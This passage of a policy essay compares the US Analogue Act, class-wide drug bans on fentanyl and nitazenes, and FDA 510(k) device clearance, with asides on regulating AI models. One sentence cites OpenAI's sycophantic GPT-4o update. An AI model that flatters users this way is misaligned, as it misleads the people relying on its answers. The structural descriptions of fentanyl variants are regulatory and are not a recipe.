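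*Makkar* is an example of the protection this can give. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in small-town Oklahoma. When questions arose about the incense they sold, they offered to let state police test it and to stop selling it until the results came in. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway. At trial, the prosecutors produced no evidence that either man knew anything about the incense's chemical structure. The judge let the jury infer that the men knew about its structure from their knowledge that its effects were like marijuana's, and excluded evidence of their offer to the police. The appeals court found both decisions wrong and vacated the convictions.

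Gorsuch left open whether the Act as a whole is too vague, and wondered whether courts would wade "deeper into an analytical swamp" with each new drug. The second way of proving knowledge is the difficult one. A seller can know a molecule's structure and sincerely believe it is not substantially similar to JWH-018. If chemists can offer only opinions on similarity, it is unclear what the seller would have to know. The first way avoids this problem, because a seller who believes the product is illegal has had enough warning. But it depends on evidence about the seller's state of mind, such as concealment or evasive behaviour, and jurors may read that evidence differently. The day after the warehouse raid, Ritchie invited a DEA agent to the company's office, named the ingredient and handed over samples. The agent had never heard of the ingredient, XLR-11, but the jury still convicted Ritchie.

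### The record in practice

Supporters of the Act can point to MDMA, a dangerous drug that the Act covered during a period when the ordinary listing process had failed. The Act also applied to people who were plainly trying to get round the law, which no list can do for a substance that nobody has yet made. Because prosecutors must prove knowledge and that the substance was intended for human consumption, the Act excludes most people who handle such chemicals innocently.

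The history of spice is less encouraging. Although the Act was in force the whole time, makers replaced their main ingredient twice in about a year and a half, each time because a listing was coming, as if only the schedules mattered. The Act may have deterred some would-be sellers, whom nobody can count, but it clearly did not stop the cycle of listing and alteration that Congress passed it to end.

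One reason may be that prosecutors seldom want these cases. *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* (Brisson, 2020), a law graduate's critique, argues that a prosecutor can bring several ordinary drug cases in the time one analogue case takes. Ordinary defendants often plead guilty because the outcome of a trial is fairly certain. An analogue defendant has more reason to fight, and the government must then pay for experts to rebut the defense's. Production has also moved from American laboratories to China, so the people prosecutors can reach are mostly importers and shopkeepers. Brisson would instead ban whole classes of drugs defined by chemical structure, as the United States has since done for fentanyl.

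The work done in one trial is of little use later. A conviction over XLR-11 doesn't make XLR-11 an analogue in the next trial, and according to Felman and colleagues the government doesn't publish the substances it regards as analogues, so a seller who wants to obey the law can't look them up. Listing a drug also takes work, but it settles the drug's status for everyone. According to Erowid's *AET Legal Status*, AET went onto Schedule I as an emergency measure on 12 March 1993, less than four months after the hearing in *Forbes*. The DEA had first found AET in an illegal laboratory in 1986 (Federal Register, 1994), so it could have listed the drug years earlier and not needed the Analogue Act.

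### No agreed measure of similarity

Chemists score how alike two molecules are when they search databases, but the score depends on which features they count. A simple method ignores hydrogen and divides the number of atoms in the parts two molecules share by the total number in both molecules, counting the shared atoms once. JWH-018 has 26 non-hydrogen atoms and XLR-11 has 24, with 16 in shared parts, so their score is 16 / (26 + 24 − 16), or 47%. The table gives the same calculation for three other drugs that have come before the courts. One is 1,4-butanediol, which the body converts into the banned sedative GHB. In *United States v. Roberts* (FindLaw), an appeals court held that the Act was clear enough to cover 1,4-butanediol.

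| Drug | Compared with | Shared atoms | Distinct atoms | Score | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA | MDA | 13 | 14 | 93% | Vagueness challenge failed |
| 1,4-butanediol | GHB | 6 | 7 | 86% | Vagueness challenge failed |
| AET | DMT | 12 | 16 | 75% | Charges dismissed as too vague |
| XLR-11 | JWH-018 | 16 | 34 | 47% | Juries split; vagueness challenge failed |

No court used this score, and other methods give different answers. Two thirds of XLR-11's atoms are in parts that it shares with JWH-018, which makes them seem much more similar than the 47% score does. AET and DMT have the same chemical formula, C12H16N2, yet the DEA chemist who compared their nitrogen groups found them dissimilar. A group of independent scientists tried to agree on a method for analogue cases but disbanded without one, according to a forensic chemist's report that Felman and colleagues cite.

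Even with an agreed method, Congress would have had to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of 60% on the score above would have made AET illegal and XLR-11 legal, the reverse of what happened to Forbes and Galecki.

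## Did it work to ban whole chemical classes in advance?

Nine years before Congress passed the Analogue Act, Britain took a different approach to altered drugs, called generic scheduling, which bans whole classes of molecules. The law describes a core structure and the changes a chemist might make to it. Every molecule that fits the description is illegal, so a jury doesn't have to decide how similar two molecules are.

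The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 began as a list of named drugs. In 1977 the British government added a description of a family based on phenethylamine, a ring of six carbon atoms with a two-carbon chain that ends in a nitrogen. Compounds made by attaching certain small groups to the ring became Class A drugs, the category with the heaviest penalties. MDMA fits that description, so it became illegal in Britain 11 years before the DEA permanently listed it in the United States.

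The ban made MDMA illegal but did not keep it out of Britain. The drug, known as ecstasy, spread through nightclubs in the late 1980s, a decade after the ban. In 2002 the government banned by name some three dozen phenethylamines that the definition had missed. The definition covered additions to the ring, so it also missed mephedrone, which has an extra oxygen atom on its chain. British websites sold this stimulant as "plant food", and it stayed legal until April 2010, when the government added a definition covering its chemical family.

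### Five changes to fentanyl

Fentanyl is a hospital painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Illegal versions date back to at least 1979, when a variant known as "China White" was killing people in California, according to *Fentanyl-related substance scheduling as an effective drug control strategy* (Weedn, Zaney and colleagues, 2021). Britain wrote a class definition for the fentanyl family in 1986. The DEA modelled its 2018 definition on Britain's, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

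A fentanyl molecule has a central ring of six atoms, five carbons and a nitrogen. A two-carbon chain runs from that nitrogen to a flat ring of six carbons. A second nitrogen, on the opposite side of the central ring, holds another flat ring and a short tail of three carbons. The American definition covers any molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes. The examples in the table were already illegal under their own names, but they show what each change looks like.

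| Part of the molecule | Change that the definition covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ring at the end of the chain | Replacing it with any other single ring | Thiofentanyl |
| The chain and its flat ring | Attaching small groups from a list, such as a fluorine atom or a short carbon chain | Alpha-methylfentanyl ("China White") |
| Central ring | Attaching small groups from a similar list | 3-methylfentanyl |
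| Flat ring on the second nitrogen | Replacing it with another flat (aromatic) ring, with or without attachments | Para-fluorofentanyl |
| Three-carbon tail | Replacing it with another tail of the same chemical type | Acetylfentanyl |

A chemist can combine these changes, so the class is large. Just four alternatives at each of five places would give 5^5 − 1 = 3,124 new molecules. Weedn and colleagues cite a government estimate of about 3,024 possible derivatives. Chemists have described more than 1,400 fentanyl analogues in print, according to *Antinociceptive Effect and Hyperalgesia of Fentanyl and Its Analogues*, though they may not all fit the American definition.

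The DEA left some changes out on purpose. The definition does not cover shortening the chain, because benzylfentanyl, whose chain is one carbon shorter than fentanyl's, has no known potential for abuse. Other omissions may be accidental. The Center for Forensic Science Research and Education (CFSRE) found a new analogue in a sample from Mississippi. CFSRE's *Fentanyl Methylene Homolog* describes the drug as not scheduled in the United States, so it apparently falls outside all five changes.

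### From emergency order to permanent law

Between 2015 and 1 February 2018, the DEA listed 17 fentanyl analogues one at a time. DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) counts at least 492 deaths that the agency learned of while reviewing them, from a limited number of places. According to Weedn and colleagues, new synthetic opioids were then appearing about every two weeks. Timothy Westlake, an emergency doctor who sat on Wisconsin's drug scheduling board, describes in *Statement of Timothy W. Westlake* (2023) having to wait for deaths to accumulate before officials could act. He designed a class ban that the state passed in November 2017.

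The DEA issued a similar emergency order for the whole country on 6 February 2018, valid for two years. To make it permanent, the agency needed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to evaluate the drugs against eight factors, including their effects on the body and their history of abuse. HHS concluded that it could not do this for a class. Most of the members were hypothetical, and some of those that scientists had tested did not act like opioids.

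Congress can schedule drugs without such an evaluation, but for years it only extended the order, ten times in all according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). China, where much of the supply came from, introduced its own class control on 1 May 2019. Its definition lists four changes to the fentanyl molecule, compared with five in the American one, but American officials consider it slightly broader because it includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

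The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the ban on the class permanent in July 2025 and copied the five changes into statute. The Attorney General may publish a list of known members, but a molecule that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on the list. Sellers can therefore look up some of what is banned, which they could not do under the Analogue Act, and a chemist can work out the rest from the definition. The HALT Fentanyl Act also applies fentanyl's mandatory minimum sentences to members of the class.

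### What happened to the supply

GAO found that in 2016 and 2017, laboratories that analyse drugs for the police reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl analogues that were not listed by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. Westlake cites nearly the same fall as evidence that the policy worked.

A footnote in GAO's report makes the fall look much smaller. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, and the later count leaves out all 5,065 reports of those drugs. Including them raises the later count to 5,852. If the earlier count included the same drugs, the fall was only 17%. Dealers were still selling the existing analogues in quantity, even if fewer new ones were appearing.

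The evidence on new analogues is more favorable to the ban. Weedn and colleagues found that new analogues dwindled in 2018, and Westlake counts only 12 between then and early 2023. The 11 individual listings can't easily explain this, because earlier listings had prompted chemists to make replacements. The class order removed the reason to make replacements, because new variants would be illegal from the start and so have no legal advantage over ordinary fentanyl.

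GAO declined to attribute the fall in reports to the American class order, because only two years of data were available and many other things could have affected the reports. One was a shift in production from China to Mexico, where criminal groups imported ingredients and made fentanyl themselves. Border seizures of fentanyl and its analogues coming from China fell from 352 in the 2018 fiscal year to 10 in the first ten months of the 2020 fiscal year, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The seizures from China had begun to fall before China's class control took effect, and the data do not separate fentanyl from its analogues. The American order probably explains much of the scarcity of new analogues, but nobody has measured how much.

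Critics of the class ban point out that overdoses kept rising after it took effect in 2018 (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 58,000 in 2020 to 71,000 in 2021, according to a letter from 14 members of Congress published by Senator Booker's office (2022). Westlake replies that the ban was never meant to stop fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation, and that the right measure is deaths from new analogues. That is a fair answer, but it also weakens Westlake's claim that thousands of people are alive because of the policy. If users took fentanyl in place of an analogue, many of the deaths would have happened anyway. Synthetic opioid deaths later fell steeply, to about 48,000 in 2024, but that fall can't be credited to the class ban either, since the ban had been in place throughout the rise.

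Prosecutors rarely used the new rule. GAO found eight prosecutions by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that only three people were sentenced under it in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, against 248 for fentanyl analogues in general. Westlake takes the low number as a sign of deterrence, while federal public defenders argued that the rule was unnecessary. Prosecutors told GAO that the rule made cases easier because they no longer needed several experts to testify about similarity, and because different juries could no longer reach different conclusions about the same molecule.

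A similar ban on a family of AI models would stop far more legitimate work, since most people who modify a model are not trying to get around a list of banned versions.

### The move to nitazenes

Nitazenes are opioids that the Swiss company CIBA first made in the 1950s while looking for painkillers. No country approved them as medicines. They are not built on fentanyl's structure, so no definition based on that structure could cover them. Some are up to 40 times as potent as fentanyl. The first to become widespread, isotonitazene, appeared in Europe, Canada and the United States in 2019, according to *Nitazenes*, a 2025 review.

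That was a year after the American class order and the same year as China's, and several researchers see a connection. The 2023 review *Old Drugs and New Challenges* suggests that illegal chemists searched old research papers for other opioids as regulators got better at controlling fentanyl analogues. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* (2026) attributes the rise of nitazenes directly to restrictions on fentanyl and its derivatives. The timing and motive fit this explanation, but neither paper tests it against others. Fentanyl itself remained plentiful in the United States, so sellers there who wanted an illegal opioid had no need to switch.

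Regulators first controlled nitazenes by name, as they had once done with fentanyl analogues. China controlled ten of them this way in 2024, and the market moved to new ones, according to *Identification and Characterization of the Designer Opioid N-Pyrrolidino Fluetonitazene in Nasal Spray* (2026). In the United States, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) added seven more by name in October 2025. In July 2026, seven years after isotonitazene appeared, a House committee approved a bill to ban the whole family, as Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026) reports.

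Britain moved to a class rule sooner. It listed more than a dozen nitazenes by name in March 2024, then brought a generic definition into force in January 2025. Recorded deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales rose from 52 in 2023 to 195 in 2024. China followed with a class control in July 2025, which may matter more because China is a major source of the drugs.

Neither control has stopped new opioids from emerging. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (2026), a study of coroners' cases in the Australian state of Victoria up to December 2025, describes new nitazenes as still emerging, though its cases end only a few months after China acted. Laboratories in Europe and North America have also begun to find opioids from another family, the orphines. A class rule makes the next legal variant harder to produce, because a chemist must find a new core structure instead of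 changing a few atoms. But the scientific literature contains many abandoned opioids, and some of the replacements are stronger than the drugs they replace.

### Harmless members of the class

The DEA defined the fentanyl class by structure alone, on the theory that similar molecules usually have similar effects. This is often true of fentanyls, but not always. *Activation of the μ-opioid receptor by alicyclic fentanyls* (2020) tested versions with a ring of carbon atoms in the tail, one of the five changes the DEA's definition covers. It measured their effect on the mu receptor, the protein through which opioids cause both euphoria and fatally slow breathing. Enlarging the ring turned strong opioids into weak ones.

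By March 2021, HHS had fully evaluated 15 known members of the class, and all 15 were opioids with a high potential for abuse. But in December of that year, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official testified to Congress on tests of about 25 of the 44 known members. Some did not activate the mu receptor, and one appeared to block it, as the overdose antidote naloxone does. Booker and colleagues complained in their letter that the government had neither published these results nor said whether it would remove the harmless drugs from Schedule I.

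Westlake disputes the testimony, saying that the supposed blocker is mirfentanil, which researchers studied in the early 1990s and which acts as an opioid at high doses. Westlake also expected DEA research to show that all 27 members tested so far activate at least one opioid receptor. Both sides could be right, because a drug can activate another opioid receptor without producing the dangerous effects of the mu receptor. So even if every member is "bioactive", some may not belong in the same category as heroin.

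The tested drugs are also a biased sample. Most came to the DEA's attention because someone was selling them, and dealers have little reason to sell a drug that doesn't work. The thousands of compounds in the class that nobody has sold probably include a larger share of inactive ones. Some of these unsold compounds may also be useful. GAO found that the DEA had separately listed 31 analogues that would otherwise have fitted the definition, and five of these were in Schedule II because doctors or vets use them.

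HHS officials suggested that the definition also require an effect on the body, which would exclude inactive molecules from the start. Congress had done this in 2012 for synthetic cannabinoids, which must both fit one of five structural classes and act on the cannabinoid receptor. The DEA objected that nobody would know whether a new drug was illegal until a laboratory had tested it, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that the class rule had removed. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that regulators should establish each drug's effects first, even if this takes longer, because the effects are what harm people. But that is close to the item-by-item review that failed to keep up in 2017.

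Another answer is to accept that a class ban will cover some drugs it shouldn't, and make those drugs easy to remove. The ordinary process for removing a drug from Schedule I is slow. HHS must evaluate the drug against all eight factors, and plaintiffs in a case about marijuana calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average. Removal has sometimes been faster for drugs under temporary control. The DEA listed benzylfentanyl in 1985 and removed it the next year when it found no evidence of potential abuse.

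In 2019 a group of federal agencies proposed a shorter review process for members of the fentanyl class. HHS would consider four factors instead of eight, and the DEA would have 90 days to act on a finding that a drug had no potential for abuse. Several bills included a similar process. One of them, the TEST Act, would also have required the government to publish its evaluations of members already tested, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rights groups urge Congress support TEST Act* (2023). The HALT Fentanyl Act left out the shorter process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Under the Act, someone could therefore go to prison for selling a molecule that turns out to be harmless.

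Removing a drug from Schedule I requires evidence, which Schedule I makes harder to collect. Researchers need approval from their institution, their state and the DEA, which together can take more than a year. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the fentanyl class between 2018 and early 2020, typically within about two months of a complete application. By July 2025, 38 researchers were registered. The agency takes such numbers as proof that the ban had little effect on research, but the numbers don't include scientists who never applied. Of the 27 registrations active in 2020, 13 were for research on detecting the drugs rather than on their effects.

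Westlake argues that the loss is theoretical because 60 years of work on fentanyls had produced no antidote. *Fentanyl-Type Antagonist of the μ-Opioid Receptor* (2024) later described a fentanyl-type molecule that blocks the receptor, though it may not fit the legal definition and is far from being a medicine.

The HALT Fentanyl Act reduces the paperwork for researchers. If a federal health, defence or veterans' agency funds the research, or the FDA has cleared the drug for trials, a scientist already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can begin 30 days after notifying the DEA, and the DEA must decide within 45 days on an application from a scientist who isn't registered. Colleagues can work under one registration, and a researcher can make small quantities without a manufacturer's licence. Scientists already registered for Schedule I work can also continue studying a drug after it joins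 the schedule if they apply within 90 days. These changes apply to all Schedule I drugs, so critics of the class ban gained more on research access than if the ban had expired.

### Banning by effect

Britain next passed a law that defines drugs by their effects rather than their chemical structure. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it a crime to produce, supply or import for human consumption any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, tobacco, caffeine, ordinary food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. Suppliers face up to seven years in prison, but possession for personal use is legal outside prisons and similar institutions.

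A chemist cannot escape this rule by finding a new core structure. But the rule covers too much, because many harmless substances affect the mind. The government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs warned in 2015 that nobody could list all the exemptions that would be needed. Parliament's definition also left it unclear what counted as an effect. In March 2016 the council advised that "poppers", inhalants that widen the blood vessels, did not act directly on the central nervous system, and ministers accepted that the Act did not cover them. In 2017 two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed when the defence argued that the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year.

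The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or withdrawing the products, and that use had fallen among adults overall. The Act succeeded against high-street shops, which have premises and a business to lose. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use persisted among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving new psychoactive substances in England and Wales halved from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then returned to 125 in 2018. The government had also brought more synthetic cannabinoids under the 1971 Act in December 2016, so the ban by effect may not have caused even the temporary fall.

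Britain has kept using class rules alongside the 2016 Act, for example to control nitazenes. These rules carry heavier penalties than the Act and cover possession, and a prosecutor only has to prove a molecule's structure.

### Sale only after approval

New Zealand tried to create a legal market for psychoactive products. Its Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 banned them by default but allowed a manufacturer to sell one after showing that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. Under this design, regulators would not have to ban each new drug as it appeared, and manufacturers would pay for the tests.

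While officials wrote the detailed rules, they gave interim approval to more than 40 products already on sale, mainly smokable synthetic cannabinoids. They withdrew products that caused serious problems and cut the number of shops from several thousand to fewer than 200. This was arguably an improvement on the unregulated trade. But concentrating sales in fewer shops made queues and intoxicated customers more visible, and reports of addiction and other harm continued. In May 2014, with an election approaching, Parliament ended all interim approvals.

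The same amendment barred the regulator from considering animal tests as evidence that a product was safe. Protesters had objected to killing animals to test recreational drugs, but toxicologists normally use such tests before giving a new drug to people. No manufacturer has found an accepted alternative, and the regulator approved no products in the decade after the amendment. An illegal trade in synthetic cannabinoids continued, and coroners linked it to dozens of deaths in 2017 and 2018.

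## How does device law clear a product by comparing it with an older one?

New Zealand required makers of recreational drugs to prove that each product was low-risk, and none has done so. American device law does not require that kind of proof from most manufacturers. A company may sell a new infusion pump once the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to a pump already legally on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the original statute. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a lawyer's defence of the system, about 98% of the devices that need FDA review before sale take this route.

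Device law's phrase "substantially equivalent" is close to the Analogue Act's "substantially similar", but under device law resemblance makes a product legal. A specialist agency decides before the sale, using evidence that the manufacturer has to supply. The manufacturer therefore gets a written answer in advance, which Galecki and Ritchie could not get.

### Three classes and a starting date

Congress set up the system in the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976, after injuries from products such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections and some deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as toothbrushes, are low-risk and only have to meet general rules on matters like labelling and good manufacturing practice. Most no longer need a 510(k). Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need more than the general rules,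 and the FDA knows enough about them to write special ones, such as performance standards. Class III devices sustain life or could cause serious injury, and nobody yet knows enough to write adequate rules for them. They normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

A new type of device starts in Class III by default, unless the FDA finds it equivalent to a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976 or to a later one that the FDA has already placed in a lower class. The new device then goes into the same class as this older device, called its predicate, and is subject to the same rules. If a novel device of modest risk has no predicate, its maker can ask the FDA to classify it directly through the De Novo procedure. Later products can then use that device as their predicate.

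The Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) explains why Congress let the FDA clear new devices by comparing them with old ones. Hospitals needed existing devices while the FDA reviewed them all, so the law let those devices stay on sale. But if only new devices had faced full review, the makers of the old ones would have had a monopoly, and improvements would have arrived slowly. Congress therefore let companies sell new devices equivalent to the old ones on the same terms.

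For high-risk devices, clearance by comparison was meant to be temporary. The FDA was supposed to require full approval for each older type, but it couldn't keep up. A full review took 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for a 510(k), according to figures given to Congress in 1987. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since the law passed had entered the market as equivalents of older devices. In 1990 the share was still 80%.

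### The test

In 1990 Congress wrote the FDA's existing practice for comparing devices into section 513(i) of the statute. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the test as a sequence of decisions, beginning with whether there is a valid predicate, the older device used for comparison. A device can still be a predicate if its maker recalled it voluntarily, but not if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

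The FDA then asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. A different disease or group of patients makes the use new only if the difference could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison with the predicate can't settle.

The FDA next compares the two devices' technology. If they have the same technological characteristics, the new one is equivalent. If the new device differs significantly in materials, design, energy source or other features, the FDA asks whether the change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the application fails regardless of the test data. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the statute limits it to requesting the minimum necessary.

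The infusion pump with a longer-lasting battery has the same use as the older pump. Its new battery chemistry is a significant change in energy source, but it raises the same questions as the old one (whether the battery overheats or dies without warning), and bench tests can answer them. A pump that set its own dose of painkiller by monitoring the patient's breathing would raise the new question of whether the software chooses the right dose, which never arose for pumps that a nurse sets by hand.

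The outcome depends heavily on how broadly the FDA reads "different questions". Congress did not define equivalence in 1976. According to a history by the National Academies, the FDA interpreted the term liberally, so many novel devices avoided full approval.

### Equivalence and safety

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as equivalent to devices sold before 1976. When Lohr sued, the manufacturer, Medtronic, argued that the federal clearance barred a claim in state court over the lead's design. The Supreme Court disagreed, quoting the appeals court's remark that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". It pointed out that a new device equivalent to a dangerous old one may be just as dangerous. The FDA had warned Medtronic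 in a letter that clearance did not mean official approval.

Lawyers who defend manufacturers think this remark is no longer true, if it ever was. Bexis (2017) suggests that it fitted the process of the 1980s at most, and the law firm Butler Snow traces it to the special treatment Congress gave to devices already on sale in 1976. They have a point, because the FDA cleared Lohr's lead eight years before the 1990 wording of section 513(i) required a device with new technology to be as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. The FDA adds that it relies partly on its earlier judgment that the predicate is reasonably safe. Equivalence is decent evidence of safety if experts actually made that judgment, but otherwise the comparison has no fixed standard, and the 1990 wording doesn't supply one.

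### Changing a device that is already cleared

Manufacturers often revise their devices, and a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), sets out which revisions require a new submission to the FDA. Manufacturers must submit again for a major change in intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design, material or energy source. Improvements can also require a new submission, because making a device much safer significantly affects its safety. The FDA does not accept amendments to an existing 510(k), so a significant change needs a new one.

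Under the FDA's guidance, a software change generally needs a new submission if it creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes the controls that prevent such harm, or significantly affects what the device does for patients. A patch that only strengthens security or only restores the specification the FDA cleared usually doesn't need one.

If the manufacturer concludes that a change does not require a new clearance, it records its reasons internally in what the industry calls a note to file. The FDA sees the note only if an inspector asks for it. The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision about its own product, but the FDA can find the manufacturer and seize the product.

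The Special 510(k) falls between the note to file and an ordinary submission, and is for a company changing its own cleared device. The company sends summaries of the tests it ran under its internal design procedures, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days instead of 90. The agency used to reserve this route for changes that did not affect the intended use or fundamental technology. Under its current guidance, eligibility depends mainly on whether well-established methods exist for testing the change and whether reviewers can judge the results from a summary. The table gives made-up examples for an infusion pump.

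| Change to a cleared pump | Likely route | Who judges it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch with no other effect | Note to file | The manufacturer |
| New battery chemistry, tested by standard methods | Special 510(k) | The FDA, from summaries |
| New pumping mechanism that standard tests don't cover | Ordinary 510(k) | The FDA, from full test reports |
| Software that sets its own dose of painkiller | De Novo or premarket approval | The FDA, without a predicate |

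A manufacturer can skip a fresh submission for some larger changes if the FDA has already authorised a change-control plan that covers them.

The FDA's guidance contains a sensible precaution against gradual drift. A company that has made four small changes under notes to file must compare the fifth version with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the fourth. It must also consider simultaneous changes both together and separately. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows why, since each part of it had looked beneficial when tested separately. But the precaution works only between clearances. Once the FDA clears the fifth version, it becomes the new baseline for the company and for any competitor that uses it as a predicate.

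### Predicate creep

A device cleared by comparison can be the predicate for another, so small accepted differences can add up along a chain. Critics call this predicate creep. The best-known case is DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used FDA records to trace its chain of predicates and found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 versions of the cup side of the joint and 15 heads and sleeves. Some devices that have served as predicates in this system had left use because they performed badly.

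Two months after the clearance, Australia's register of joint replacements reported that surgeons were having to replace the ASR XL unusually often. In 2010 the register for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed another operation within five years, more than four times the figure for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the product worldwide that year. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to conduct follow-up studies (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012).

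Metal-on-metal hips are not a fair test of comparison as Congress designed it, because they were in Class III, and Congress had told the FDA in 1990 to finish moving such devices to full approval. Ardaugh and colleagues counted 19 types of Class III device that could still use the 510(k) route at the end of 2012. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. Even so, the hips' ancestry shows how long a chain of comparisons can grow before anyone checks the latest device against clinical results.

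A made-up example shows how each comparison in a chain of devices can look sound. Suppose an implant has ten design features and fails in 2% of patients within five years. Nine models follow, each using the one before as its predicate. Each changes one feature that no earlier model had changed, and each fails 20% more often than its predicate, so model n fails in 2% × 1.2^(n−1) of patients.

| Model | Features shared with its predicate | Features shared with model 1 | Failures within five years |
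|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10 of 10 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.3% |

This can happen without anyone cheating. A trial would need about 21,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.4%, and most 510(k) applications involve no trial. About 130 patients in each group would be enough to detect the gap between model 1 and model 10, but no step in the process requires that comparison. If the rule had prohibited any model from failing more than 20% more often than model 1, and the FDA had been able to measure this, it would have refused model 3.

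The example is pessimistic in assuming that every change raises the failure rate, since real changes are often improvements. If each change were equally likely to multiply or divide the rate by 1.2, nine changes would typically move it about three steps, a factor of 1.7 either way. That is much less than fivefold, but the typical movement still grows with the length of the chain. Some lines of AI models on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations, so this movement matters for any comparison test for models, such as the EU's.

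Medical AI shows how a product's function can creep from one clearance to the next. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicate networks of AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). More than a third descended directly from a device that contained no AI. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain. A program that sharpens a scan and one that looks for tumours in it work on the same image, but evidence that the first works is little help in judging how often the second misses tumours. The researchers saw these changes in task as a safety concern, though they studied the devices' ancestry and didn't measure harm to patients.

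### What recalls can tell us

Most of the statistical evidence on the 510(k) route comes from recalls. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) checked how devices had reached the market in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, those where the fault could cause serious injury or death. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through full approval. Another eight were exempt from review.

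Zuckerman and colleagues show that many devices capable of killing someone entered the market by the route meant for moderate risks. The recall figures don't show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than fully approved ones. If about 98% of reviewed devices use the 510(k) route, then their 71% of serious recalls is less than their share of devices. Devices with full approval make up 2% of the total but 19% of the serious recalls, so their recall rate is roughly 13 times as high. This comparison is rough because the 98% covers a different period. The higher rate also doesn't show that full approval makes devices worse, since the riskiest products are the ones that need it.

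Two studies published in *JAMA* in 2023 examined whether a device's risk of recall is related to the choice of predicate. Everhart and colleagues studied more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 and found that about 11% later had a recall in one of the FDA's two more serious categories. A device was more likely to be recalled if its predicate was under recall when the device was cleared. Kadakia and colleagues studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a recall in the most serious category between 2017 and 2021. Among the devices whose predicates they could examine, about 44% had relied on one with a recall of the same severity. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as other devices to have a serious recall.

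This is good evidence that a predicate's record predicts problems in later devices, but weaker evidence that a bad predicate causes them. Some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, are so hazardous that both the predicates and the devices cleared by comparison with them would tend to be recalled even if every reviewer did a perfect job. But prediction may be enough for a regulator deciding which devices to examine more closely.

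In a 2011 report commissioned by the FDA, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body within the National Academies, concluded that a test of equivalence cannot be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness. It advised the FDA to design a replacement for the 510(k) process instead of repairing it, but the FDA kept the process. The committee also said it had no reason to think the devices then in use were generally unsafe.

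### The case for keeping comparison

Serious recalls are rare relative to clearances. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), so the 80 recalls that Zuckerman and colleagues counted over five years amount to about one for every 190 clearances. Everhart's 11% is much higher because it includes less serious recalls, many of which end with a new label or software fix and leave the device in use. Recalls miss harm that nobody reports or traces to a device, so neither figure measures safety directly.

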